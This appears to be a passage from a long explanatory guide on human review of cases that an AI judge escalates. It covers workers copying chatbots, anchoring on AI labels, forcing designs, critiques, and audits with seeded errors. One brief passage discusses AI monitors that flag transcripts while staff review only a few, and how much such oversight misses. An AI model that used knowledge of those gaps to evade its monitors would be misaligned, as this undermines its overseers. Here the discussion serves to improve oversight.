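Now suppose each worker has a one-in-three chance of getting the answer from the same model as the judge. When the judge is right, a worker is right with probability

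$$\tfrac23 \times 0.7 + \tfrac13 \approx 0.80,$$

and the vote is right about 94% of the time. When the judge is wrong, copying workers are always wrong, so a worker is right with probability

$$\tfrac23 \times 0.7 \approx 0.47,$$

and the vote is right only about 44% of the time. Overall accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 0.94 + 0.4 \times 0.44 \approx 0.74.$$

Copying the judge lowers the vote's accuracy from 84% to 74%, which adds about 190 errors in a queue of 2,000 cases. The vote's agreement with the judge rises from about 57% to 79%, so a manager who measured quality by agreement would think the crowd had improved. The correction rate, the share of the judge's mistakes that the crowd fixes, drops from 84% to 44%. The false override rate improves from 16% to 6%, because workers who copy the judge never overrule it when it is right.

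The problem would be hard to see in individual workers' results, because their average accuracy falls only from 70% to 67%. If their mistakes were still unrelated, a vote of five such workers would be right 79% of the time. The further drop to 74% comes from workers making the same mistake. In about 21% of cases, at least three of the five have copied the judge's answer, so it wins the vote whatever the other two think.

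The calculation assumes that workers are equally likely to copy on every case, that when a worker doesn't copy, their accuracy is the same whether or not the judge is right, and that the mistakes workers make without copying are unrelated. The one-in-three rate comes from the studies of written answers, and the rate for clicks could be quite different. The vote's accuracy is 82% if each worker copies 10% of the time and 68% if each copies half the time.

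Which chatbot the workers use also matters. In the table, the chance of copying is again one in three, and any chatbot other than the judge makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's.

| What copying workers use | Accuracy of the vote | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no copying) | 84% | 57% |
| The judge's own model, 60% accurate | 74% | 79% |
| One other chatbot, 60% accurate | 74% | 55% |
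| A different chatbot for each worker, all 60% accurate and with unrelated mistakes | 79% | 56% |
| One better chatbot, 90% accurate | 89% | 58% |

If all the copying workers use the same chatbot, other than the judge and no better than it, accuracy drops just as far, but agreement with the judge hardly changes. A builder who checks for copying by looking for high agreement with the judge would miss this. Accuracy drops less if the workers use different chatbots, but real models share many mistakes, so it would probably be between 74% and 79%.

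A better chatbot can improve the vote, but in this example it must be right about 79% of the time for copying to do no harm. That is well above each worker's 70%, because the copied answers are all right or all wrong together. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the vote is right 89% of the time, so the customer would do slightly better by asking the chatbot directly and would not have to pay five people.

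Workers may copy mainly when they are stuck. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the cases and can only guess on the rest. Their vote is then right 79% of the time. If they all copy the 60%-accurate judge instead of guessing, accuracy rises to 83%, but on those cases they unanimously approve every mistake the judge made.

### When AI help improves the work

AI help can raise quality in other ways. In the Prolific summary experiment, summaries classed as AI-written kept 40.1% of the key terms from the original abstracts, compared with 31.2% for those classed as human. An earlier study found that this measure closely tracked people's ratings of quality. Workers told directly not to use AI kept fewer key terms, perhaps because they were afraid to reuse phrases from the abstract. A strict ban can therefore make honest work worse without stopping all AI use.

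Summaries that keep more key terms aren't necessarily more accurate, and the AI summaries were also much more alike. That similarity doesn't harm a customer who wants one good summary, but it is a serious drawback in a fallback layer. The crowd in He and colleagues' 2024 study corrected some of GPT-4's mistakes, which people can't do when their answers match the AI's. A builder who wants a second AI opinion can add one openly, pay for it once and give it a suitable weight in the vote.

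A worker can use AI to translate a slang term or find the official guidance on a drug interaction and still judge the case alone. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers about AI use, and about half of those who answered thought it was acceptable in some circumstances, such as polishing language, working on factual tasks or helping non-native speakers. About 12% said it never was. These researchers had written answers in mind, where AI can polish the language without changing the worker's opinion. Labeling involves no writing, so a worker who asks a chatbot which label to choose has handed over the whole task.

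Clearer tasks may also reduce copying without the drawbacks of a ban. Many of the AI users Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed said they turned to it when instructions were unclear. Some researchers in the 2026 survey thought fair pay and enough time made AI use less likely. This fits the earlier evidence on pay, since a worker with five minutes for a twenty-minute case can do little but skip it, guess or ask a chatbot. None of these studies tested whether better pay reduces copying, but a builder could find out by paying randomly chosen workers for more time and comparing their scores with those of the other workers.

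A builder can also make it safe for workers to admit using AI. The builder could put an "I used an AI tool" option beside each answer and pay workers in full whether or not they select it. Mercor's policy of immediate removal deters some people but gives everyone else a strong reason to hide their AI use. Some workers will still hide it without a penalty, but when one does admit it, the builder can drop that answer from the vote and ask another worker.

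## Showing workers the AI's answer first

To save time, builders often put the AI's label on the task screen and ask workers to approve or change it. A builder may therefore be giving workers an AI's answers while trying to stop them from secretly asking an AI.

### What suggestions do to the labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much AI suggestions change the final labels. They recruited 410 workers through Prolific and collected more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers read each quote and chose any of 20 themes that applied, such as "Employers" or "Not wanting to get the virus". Five workers labelled each quote, and a theme normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

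A control group saw only the quotes. A second group also saw a list of GPT-4's tags headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". For a fourth, the form itself highlighted GPT-4's choices. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose, depending on how many of the five workers had to agree.

| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
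|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions, which differed by only six points at the usual threshold. Telling workers that the list came from an AI therefore gave little protection. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimous votes, at 38%.

The suggestions didn't save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Workers failed 11.6% of the understanding checks, and the rate didn't differ significantly between groups. But Schroeder and colleagues had picked check questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so the checks could identify workers who had misunderstood the task but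 not those who went along with GPT-4 on a doubtful quote.

### How suggestions inflate a model's score

Developers often use human labels to test a model, and a common measure is the *F1 score*. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, with recall $R$, the share of the answer key's labels that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a model gives a theme to 20 quotes, while the crowd, working alone, gives it to 10, and they have 8 quotes in common. Measured against the crowd's labels, the model has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect. If the crowd instead sees the model's suggestions first and gives the theme to 18 quotes, 16 of them the same as the model's, the F1 score rises to 0.84, although the model's labels haven't changed.

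In the experiment, too, each model scored higher against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its list. For Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about New Yorkers. Unassisted workers applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while workers who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

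A benchmark labelled by workers who saw one model's suggestions also favours that model over its rivals. GPT-4 and Llama scored nearly the same when unassisted workers supplied the answer key. Schroeder and colleagues found that if the key consisted entirely of GPT-4's labels, Llama would score 0.62, while GPT-4 would score 1 by definition. Labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions would probably fall between these two keys and put GPT-4 ahead of an equally good rival.

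In a fallback pipeline, the same mistake can leave the confidence threshold too low. Suppose people working alone disagree with the judge on 15% of a large calibration set, and the builder will accept at most 10%. If workers see the judge's labels and approve half of those they would otherwise have changed, the measured disagreement falls to 7.5%. The threshold now passes, and cases that should go to a person no longer do. Workers who label a benchmark or calibration set therefore shouldn't see the labels of the model it will be used to test.

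None of this shows that the workers became less accurate. Whether a quote expresses "Resilience, Connection, & Hope" is a matter of interpretation, and agreement among workers who labelled alone was only low or medium. With 20 themes to consider, some of those workers probably overlooked themes that fitted, and GPT-4's list may have reminded the assisted workers of such themes. The unassisted vote is a useful record of what this crowd thought without an AI's influence, but it isn't a set of correct answers.

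### Justified reliance and rubber-stamping

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell right AI advice from wrong and acting accordingly. To measure it, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts decisions into four outcomes, based on whether the person followed or overrode the AI and whether the AI was right.

Agreement with the AI combines these outcomes. Suppose three workers each review the same 100 yes-or-no answers from the AI, 60 of which are correct.

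| Worker | Right answers kept, of 60 | Wrong answers changed, of 40 | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Checks each answer | 54 | 20 | 74% | 74% |
| Changes about a quarter at random | 44 | 10 | 74% | 54% |

The worker who checks the AI's answers and the one who changes them at random agree with the AI equally often. The checker approves 90% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, while the random worker approves about three-quarters of both. Workers who rubber-stamp approve wrong answers about as often as right ones.

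### Tasks with known answers

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people working with an AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' $g = -0.23$, a gap of roughly 0.23 standard deviations).

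*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the average in the same analysis combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone ($g = +0.46$). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$).

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. People with AI help again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). Crowd workers gained less from AI help than other participants did. The agents may have misread some papers, since Vaccaro and colleagues checked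 only 30 at each stage, but the overall pattern matches the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

Combining people with AI is more likely to help in an escalation queue than in most settings, because the queue should in principle contain the cases where people do better than the AI. But the AI's low confidence in a case doesn't guarantee that people will do better on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that the AI was right on 60.5% of its low-confidence cases and a majority vote of Prolific workers was right on 71.3%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a harder mixture of questions, including specialist science and deception detection. On the cases where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and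 Prolific workers only 28.4%.

Workers also catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 Prolific workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules for what to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Every worker saw an AI label, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors workers would have missed without one.

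Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a label. Workers who had to enter the right number whenever they rejected the AI's rejected fewer labels, both right and wrong. They therefore missed more errors, though their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66% without the extra work). Many review forms create the same bias, because approving takes one click and correcting takes typing. Workers who distrusted AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct labels. A bonus for the top 10% of workers made no clear difference.

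Experts are less likely to follow an AI's wrong answers, but they still sometimes do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. More experienced radiologists were less affected. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific workers on decisions about tutoring. The two groups did about equally well on the same cases without AI suggestions, but the Prolific workers followed wrong AI labels more often.

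Adding reviewers protects less than a builder might expect, because they all see the same AI answer. Suppose a wrong answer from the AI lowers each worker's chance of choosing the right one from 60% to 45%. Even if the workers' remaining mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a majority of five is right falls from 68% to 41%, a drop of 27 points compared with 15 for a single worker.

### Answering before seeing the AI's label

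One way to reduce anchoring is to delay showing workers the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 Mechanical Turk workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or answer before seeing it, with the option to revise. The researchers call these three designs *cognitive forcing* because they interrupt automatic acceptance of the suggestion. The table shows how often workers identified the right ingredient. Its last column reweights the results for a queue in which the AI is right 60% of the time.

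| What workers saw | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong | Estimate for a 60% queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 43% |
| AI's answer at once | 56% | 8% | 46% |
| AI's answer after a delay or on request | 57% | 27% | 51% |

Showing workers the AI's answer at once removed most of their ability to answer correctly when the AI was wrong. Forcing restored nearly half of that ability with little loss of accuracy elsewhere, and by this estimate it would be the best of the three conditions for an escalation queue. If the AI were right less than about 45% of the time, hiding its answer would be better. All three groups scored below 75%, which a worker could have reached by accepting every suggestion.

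Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't favour answering first over waiting. Answering first does have the practical advantage of giving the builder an independent judgment. If the pipeline stores both answers, the first can go into a benchmark, and the builder can see how often the AI's label changes people's minds. But workers who know the AI's answer is coming may put less thought into their own first answer, so it is worth paying for accuracy on both.

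People keep their own first answer over the AI's mainly when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, after controlling for which answer was right. Confident participants therefore kept wrong first answers as well as right ones.

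Results for other delays are mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made people wait ten seconds with the AI's recommendation visible whenever they reported very high trust in it, and their final decisions became more accurate. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

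Workers should be able to answer "I don't know" before they see the AI's answer, because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people choose that option less often after seeing an AI's advice, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

### Explanations, confidence and evidence

An explanation can help a worker notice a bad answer, but it can also make the answer more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A highlighted contract clause meets that condition if the worker can read it and see whether it supports the AI's claim, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning about a drug interaction doesn't if the worker would have to learn pharmacology to check it.

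Jain and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for a fallback layer, because the workers saw only cases the AI would have escalated. Workers decided whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. The AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Ten separate groups of Prolific workers, averaging 72 people each, saw either no output from the assistant or one of nine displays. The table gives workers' individual accuracy for the main designs.

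| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Worse |
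| Two full answers with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The fullest displays helped most when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Only search results with quotations helped in one case without doing harm in the other, raising overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Workers still had to reach their own verdict, and a quotation from a reliable page can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

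Showing the AI's confidence didn't solve the problem in either experiment. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, adding the AI's uncertainty to an explanation made no significant difference. The fact-checkers relied too much on the AI when its verdict came with a confidence score, while the evidence of harm from a verdict alone fell just short of significance. In an escalation queue, workers also learn little from the score, since every case is there because the AI was unsure.

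Xu and colleagues tried to convey uncertainty differently, by showing workers the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Workers' accuracy on the low-confidence cases rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%. Workers improved by 17.4 points where the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. With 122 test cases, that is about eight more right answers where the AI was right and four more where it was wrong, and the second gain could be due to chance. Workers also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

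The advantage of showing evidence may not last. When Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident ratings with majority votes from workers who saw quotations, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with votes from unassisted workers. But the unassisted votes came from an earlier round, and many of the same people could take part again, so practice may account for some of the gain. By a later round, unassisted workers' individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, showing quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full display with verdicts and confidence reduced it. The display may therefore need to change as workers improve.

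The order in which workers see the material may also matter. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and then let them research the questions online. Afterwards, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They had read the conclusion before looking for evidence, whereas the fact-checkers who did best saw evidence without a conclusion.

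### Arguments for both sides

Another approach is to give the worker the best case for each answer. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 Prolific workers answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and an invented language, with help from a chatbot they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read an AI-written argument for each answer. These workers did better on questions where the chatbot's own answer was wrong, but not significantly better overall, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Neither group beat the 75% the chatbot scored alone.

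In *debate*, two AI systems argue with each other over several rounds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 Prolific workers judge claims about COVID-19 before and after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned side. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When workers began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% of their final answers were still right.

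Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar contrast with newer models and unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. By design, about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

These results are better than those of Recchia and colleagues partly because the single adviser was wrong half the time. Hearing the other side is most valuable when the AI's answer is often wrong, as it may be in an escalation queue. Yet the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study also worked on such a queue, and two opposing AI answers neither helped nor harmed them. They saw only one round of argument and spent about four minutes on each item, compared with 11 minutes in the COVID-19 experiment. At $15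 an hour, 11 minutes costs $2.75 per judgment, so a builder might reserve debate for cases where a first panel of workers disagrees.

### Critiques that point to specific flaws

The evidence that AI help reveals missed errors is clearest when the AI tells the reviewer where to look. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people who read AI-written critiques alongside a summary found about 50% more flaws than people without them. Explanations are useful when they make checking easier, and a good critique can do this because confirming that line 12 of a program mishandles a file path is usually easier than searching the whole program for the fault.

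In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this on the contractors who review ChatGPT's work for OpenAI. They trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on specific passages of code, partly by having contractors insert subtle bugs for it to find. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they removed some of the bugs it had invented. Their reviews still contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those of contractors working alone.

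The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". A person reviewed each answer it flagged, with the critique in view, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem seriously lowered the rating. A second contractor rating "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

That comparison probably overstates how much a critique helps someone reading a given answer. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. There was also no answer key to show whether critiques had led some reviewers to report problems that didn't exist. The flagging is still useful to builders, because a critic can find doubtful cases among answers that everyone else has approved.

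McAleese and colleagues' contractors weren't a typical crowd. They reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. A worker with no programming experience and only 40 seconds could not identify invented bugs the same way, and might reject a good answer because a critique sounded authoritative.

Critiques can also anchor people to the problems listed. Contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments, but less often added their own. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which proposes AI support for reviewers of scientific papers, likewise warns that a detailed critique can steer which issues people attend to. Reviewers may then be less likely to notice a flaw the critic missed than if they had seen no critique. A builder can reduce this risk by asking workers to record problems before they see the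 critique, and by including some answers in which the critic has missed a known error.

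## Testing whether the layer corrects errors

Published studies can't tell a builder how many of the judge's mistakes a particular group of reviewers will catch, because that depends on the crowd, the cases and the task screen. The builder can find out with an audit in five steps:

1. Experts label a random sample of escalated cases.
2. Experts label a random sample of the cases the judge kept.
3. The builder adds known AI errors and known right answers to the live queue.
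4. Some reviewers see the AI's label and others don't.
5. The builder checks whether reviewers make the same mistakes as the judge.

### What routine statistics miss

A pipeline can easily record how often reviewers agree with each other, agree with the AI and override it, but none of these rates shows whether reviewers correct errors. Agreement also rises when reviewers share mistakes or rubber-stamp the AI's output.

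The override rate counts changes, whether or not they improve the labels. Suppose the AI judge got 800 of 2,000 escalated yes-or-no cases wrong, and reviewers changed 660 of its labels. If they picked those labels at random, they would fix about 264 errors and make 396 correct labels wrong, leaving 932 errors. More discerning reviewers could also change 660 labels but fix 480 errors and make 180 correct labels wrong, leaving 500 errors. Both groups override the AI judge 33% of the time and agree with it 67% of the time.

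Companies also use agreement to justify replacing experts with an AI judge, if the AI's ratings match the experts' closely enough on a small set of items. Kim (2026) objects in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that high agreement doesn't show that the AI is rating the same quality as the experts, and that agreement varies between kinds of item. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (1 is perfect) across 21 aspects of the communication.

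### Expert labels on both sides of the threshold

The experts should label cases separately, without seeing the AI's label or the workers' answers. The sample has to be random, because cases that drew complaints or split the vote aren't typical of the queue. If the judge is right on 60% of escalated cases, a sample of 200 will contain about 80 of its errors. If the crowd corrected 48 of those, its measured correction rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 70%. If the experts still disagree about a case after discussing it, the builder should count it as open and report the share of open cases separately.

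The second sample covers cases that no reviewer saw. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are. They can end up seeing only a tiny share. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that staff review about 50 of them. Reading the most suspicious transcripts is a sensible way to find problems, but only a random sample of the unflagged ones can show how many problems the monitors miss.

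In the running example of 10,000 items, the judge kept 8,000 and got 5% of them wrong. A random sample of 400 of these would contain about 20 errors, from which the builder could estimate that the judge had made between 260 and 610 confident errors. If the experts found no errors in the sample, there could still be about 60 in the 8,000. Since people tend to miss rare errors, the builder should mix some known errors into the sample and check that the experts find them.

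### Adding known errors and right answers

The expert-labelled escalated cases can also serve as test items. If the AI judge is wrong on 40% of the queue, experts have to settle about 500 cases to collect 200 real AI errors, which costs about $10,700 at the earlier estimate of $21 per usable gold question. The builder puts the 200 errors back into the queue with 200 cases the AI got right, and sends them to workers who haven't seen them. If the task screen normally shows the AI's label, it should show the original label for these cases. The test cases should also go through the usual vote, because the audit tests the final label as well as the individual workers.

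Suppose the reviewers correct 120 of the 200 errors and wrongly change 30 of the 200 right answers. Their correction rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53–67%, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Their false override rate is 15% (about 11–21%). Someone who changes labels at random, or never changes any, gets the same score on both measures. The difference between the two rates, here 45 percentage points, therefore measures *discernment*, the ability to tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

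The two rates also predict how many errors will remain. If the judge gets $E$ cases wrong and $R$ right, and reviewers have a correction rate of $c$ and a false override rate of $f$, then on yes-or-no questions

$$\text{errors left} = E(1-c) + Rf.$$

In the queue of 2,000 with 800 AI errors, this crowd fixes 480 and adds 180:

$$800 \times 0.4 + 1{,}200 \times 0.15 = 320 + 180 = 500.$$

Given the uncertainty in both rates, the number left could plausibly be anywhere from 420 to 580.

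Review reduces errors only if $Ec$ is larger than $Rf$. This crowd's correction rate is four times its false override rate, so it helps only while the judge is less than 80% accurate on the queue. Suppose the builder installs a better judge that is right on 90% of escalated cases. If the crowd's two rates stay the same, the crowd will fix 120 of the judge's 200 errors and add 270 new ones, leaving 350 errors. The builder therefore has to repeat the audit whenever the judge changes.

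### Planted threats at airports

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Airports have good evidence on this because they have long tested security staff with planted threats. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether it had planted a threat.

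Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted threats also caught more real items, so planted threats were useful for comparing screeners. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted threats, so a builder who relied on the planted-threat rate would have overestimated how many real threats they would find.

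Some planted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images of planted threats and judged 34% unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a follow-up experiment with 83 screeners, found that threats were easier to spot when they lined up badly with the rest of the bag. But fixing the alignment would raise the share of planted threats that screeners miss only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so bad alignment probably explains only a small part of the gap between planted and real items.

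An AI error that someone writes for a test can stand out in a similar way. Using the judge's own past errors avoids this, but experts had to find those errors and agree on them, so a mistake that fools the experts never becomes a test case. The 60% correction rate in the example is therefore probably too high for the live queue. If reviewers correct only 45% of real errors, 620 errors will remain instead of 500. If they correct less than 22.5%, the crowd adds more errors than it fixes.

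Airports' experience also suggests how to run the test:

- **Number of test items.** Airports usually plant threats in 1–4% of bags. At 3%, a queue of 2,000 cases would include about 60 test items, so collecting 400 results would take nearly seven such queues. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison between people. Decisions that affect someone's job need a more reliable score, which took 214 on average.
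- **Fresh items.** Screeners' scores rose over the four years, perhaps because they improved or because they had seen the same images before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.
- **Right answers.** The airport's system didn't record false alarms properly, so the researchers couldn't tell sharp-eyed screeners from those who raised the alarm too readily. A builder avoids this by including known right answers.
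- **Feedback.** A screener who learns that the system hasn't planted a threat may assume that the bag is safe. Feedback on test items can help reviewers notice rare errors, as described earlier, but they need to know that ordinary cases contain errors too.

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists a similar test for automated decisions as an option. In this "mystery shopping", an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree. The ICO also expects organisations to log when reviewers challenge or override a decision, and why.

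### Reviewing with and without the AI's label

Seeded errors show how often reviewers catch mistakes, but not whether the task screen contributes to the ones they miss. To test this, the builder can randomly hide the AI's label from some reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used this kind of comparison for court cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. Two groups worked in separate rooms with the same case files and a ten-minute timer, but only one saw an AI's recommendations and citations. The researchers had expert-style reference labels to check both groups' decisions against.

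A builder might get these results from 100 test cases in each cell:

| | AI's label hidden | AI's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers right when the AI was wrong | 70% | 50% |
| Reviewers right when the AI was right | 75% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time | 73% | 74% |

Overall accuracy is almost the same whether or not reviewers see the AI's label, but they catch 70% of its errors when the label is hidden and 50% when it is shown. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 33 points, so a builder should run a larger test before redesigning the screen for a small gain. If the AI's accuracy on the queue later fell to 50%, overall accuracy would be 72.5% with the label hidden and 70% with it shown.

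Reviewers who can't see the label may still get the same answer from a chatbot, which the last step of the audit looks for.

### Whether reviewers share the judge's mistakes

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure whether a checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks. Ghanem developed it for software, where one AI may write a program and another may test it. Applied to a fallback layer, it is

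$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the judge's own errors that reviewers miss}}{\text{share of independently chosen errors that reviewers miss}}.$$

To get the second figure, the builder puts wrong labels on randomly chosen cases, whether or not the judge would have got them wrong. A ratio of 1 means reviewers are as good at catching the judge's errors as other errors. A ratio above 1 means they tend to fail on the same cases as the judge.

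Suppose half the 2,000 cases are straightforward and half are confusing. On the straightforward ones, the judge is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers miss 10% of wrong labels. On the confusing ones, the judge is wrong 70% of the time and reviewers miss 60% of wrong labels. If the builder puts wrong labels on random cases, reviewers will miss 35% of them. But 700 of the judge's 800 errors are on confusing cases, so reviewers will miss 430 of its errors, or 54%. The ratio of the second miss rate to the first is about 1.5. A builder who had tested only with random wrong labels would have expected 280 missed errors.

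A high ratio doesn't prove that workers are copying an AI, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

When there are more than two possible labels, workers' wrong answers can help show whether they are copying an AI or just finding the cases hard. Suppose a few trusted reviewers label the same cases under supervision, without access to a chatbot. When they and the judge are both wrong, they choose the same label as the judge 40% of the time. If the crowd does so 70% of the time with the judge's label hidden, many workers are probably using an AI similar to the judge. The builder can then compare each worker's labels with those of popular chatbots, using the method in the section on undisclosed AI use.

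### Correcting scores for imperfect judges

Sometimes a builder only needs to know an overall rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. An AI judge can estimate it cheaply, but its mistakes will bias the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that medical researchers have long used for imperfect tests. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

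$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $q_1$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The builder estimates both from a calibration set with human labels.

For example, a judge might accept 90% of right answers and reject 70% of wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time, the judge accepts 66% of its answers, and the formula converts that 66% back to 60%. If another chatbot is right 90% of the time, the judge accepts only 84% of its answers. Without the correction, the weaker chatbot's score is six points too high and the stronger one's is six points too low.

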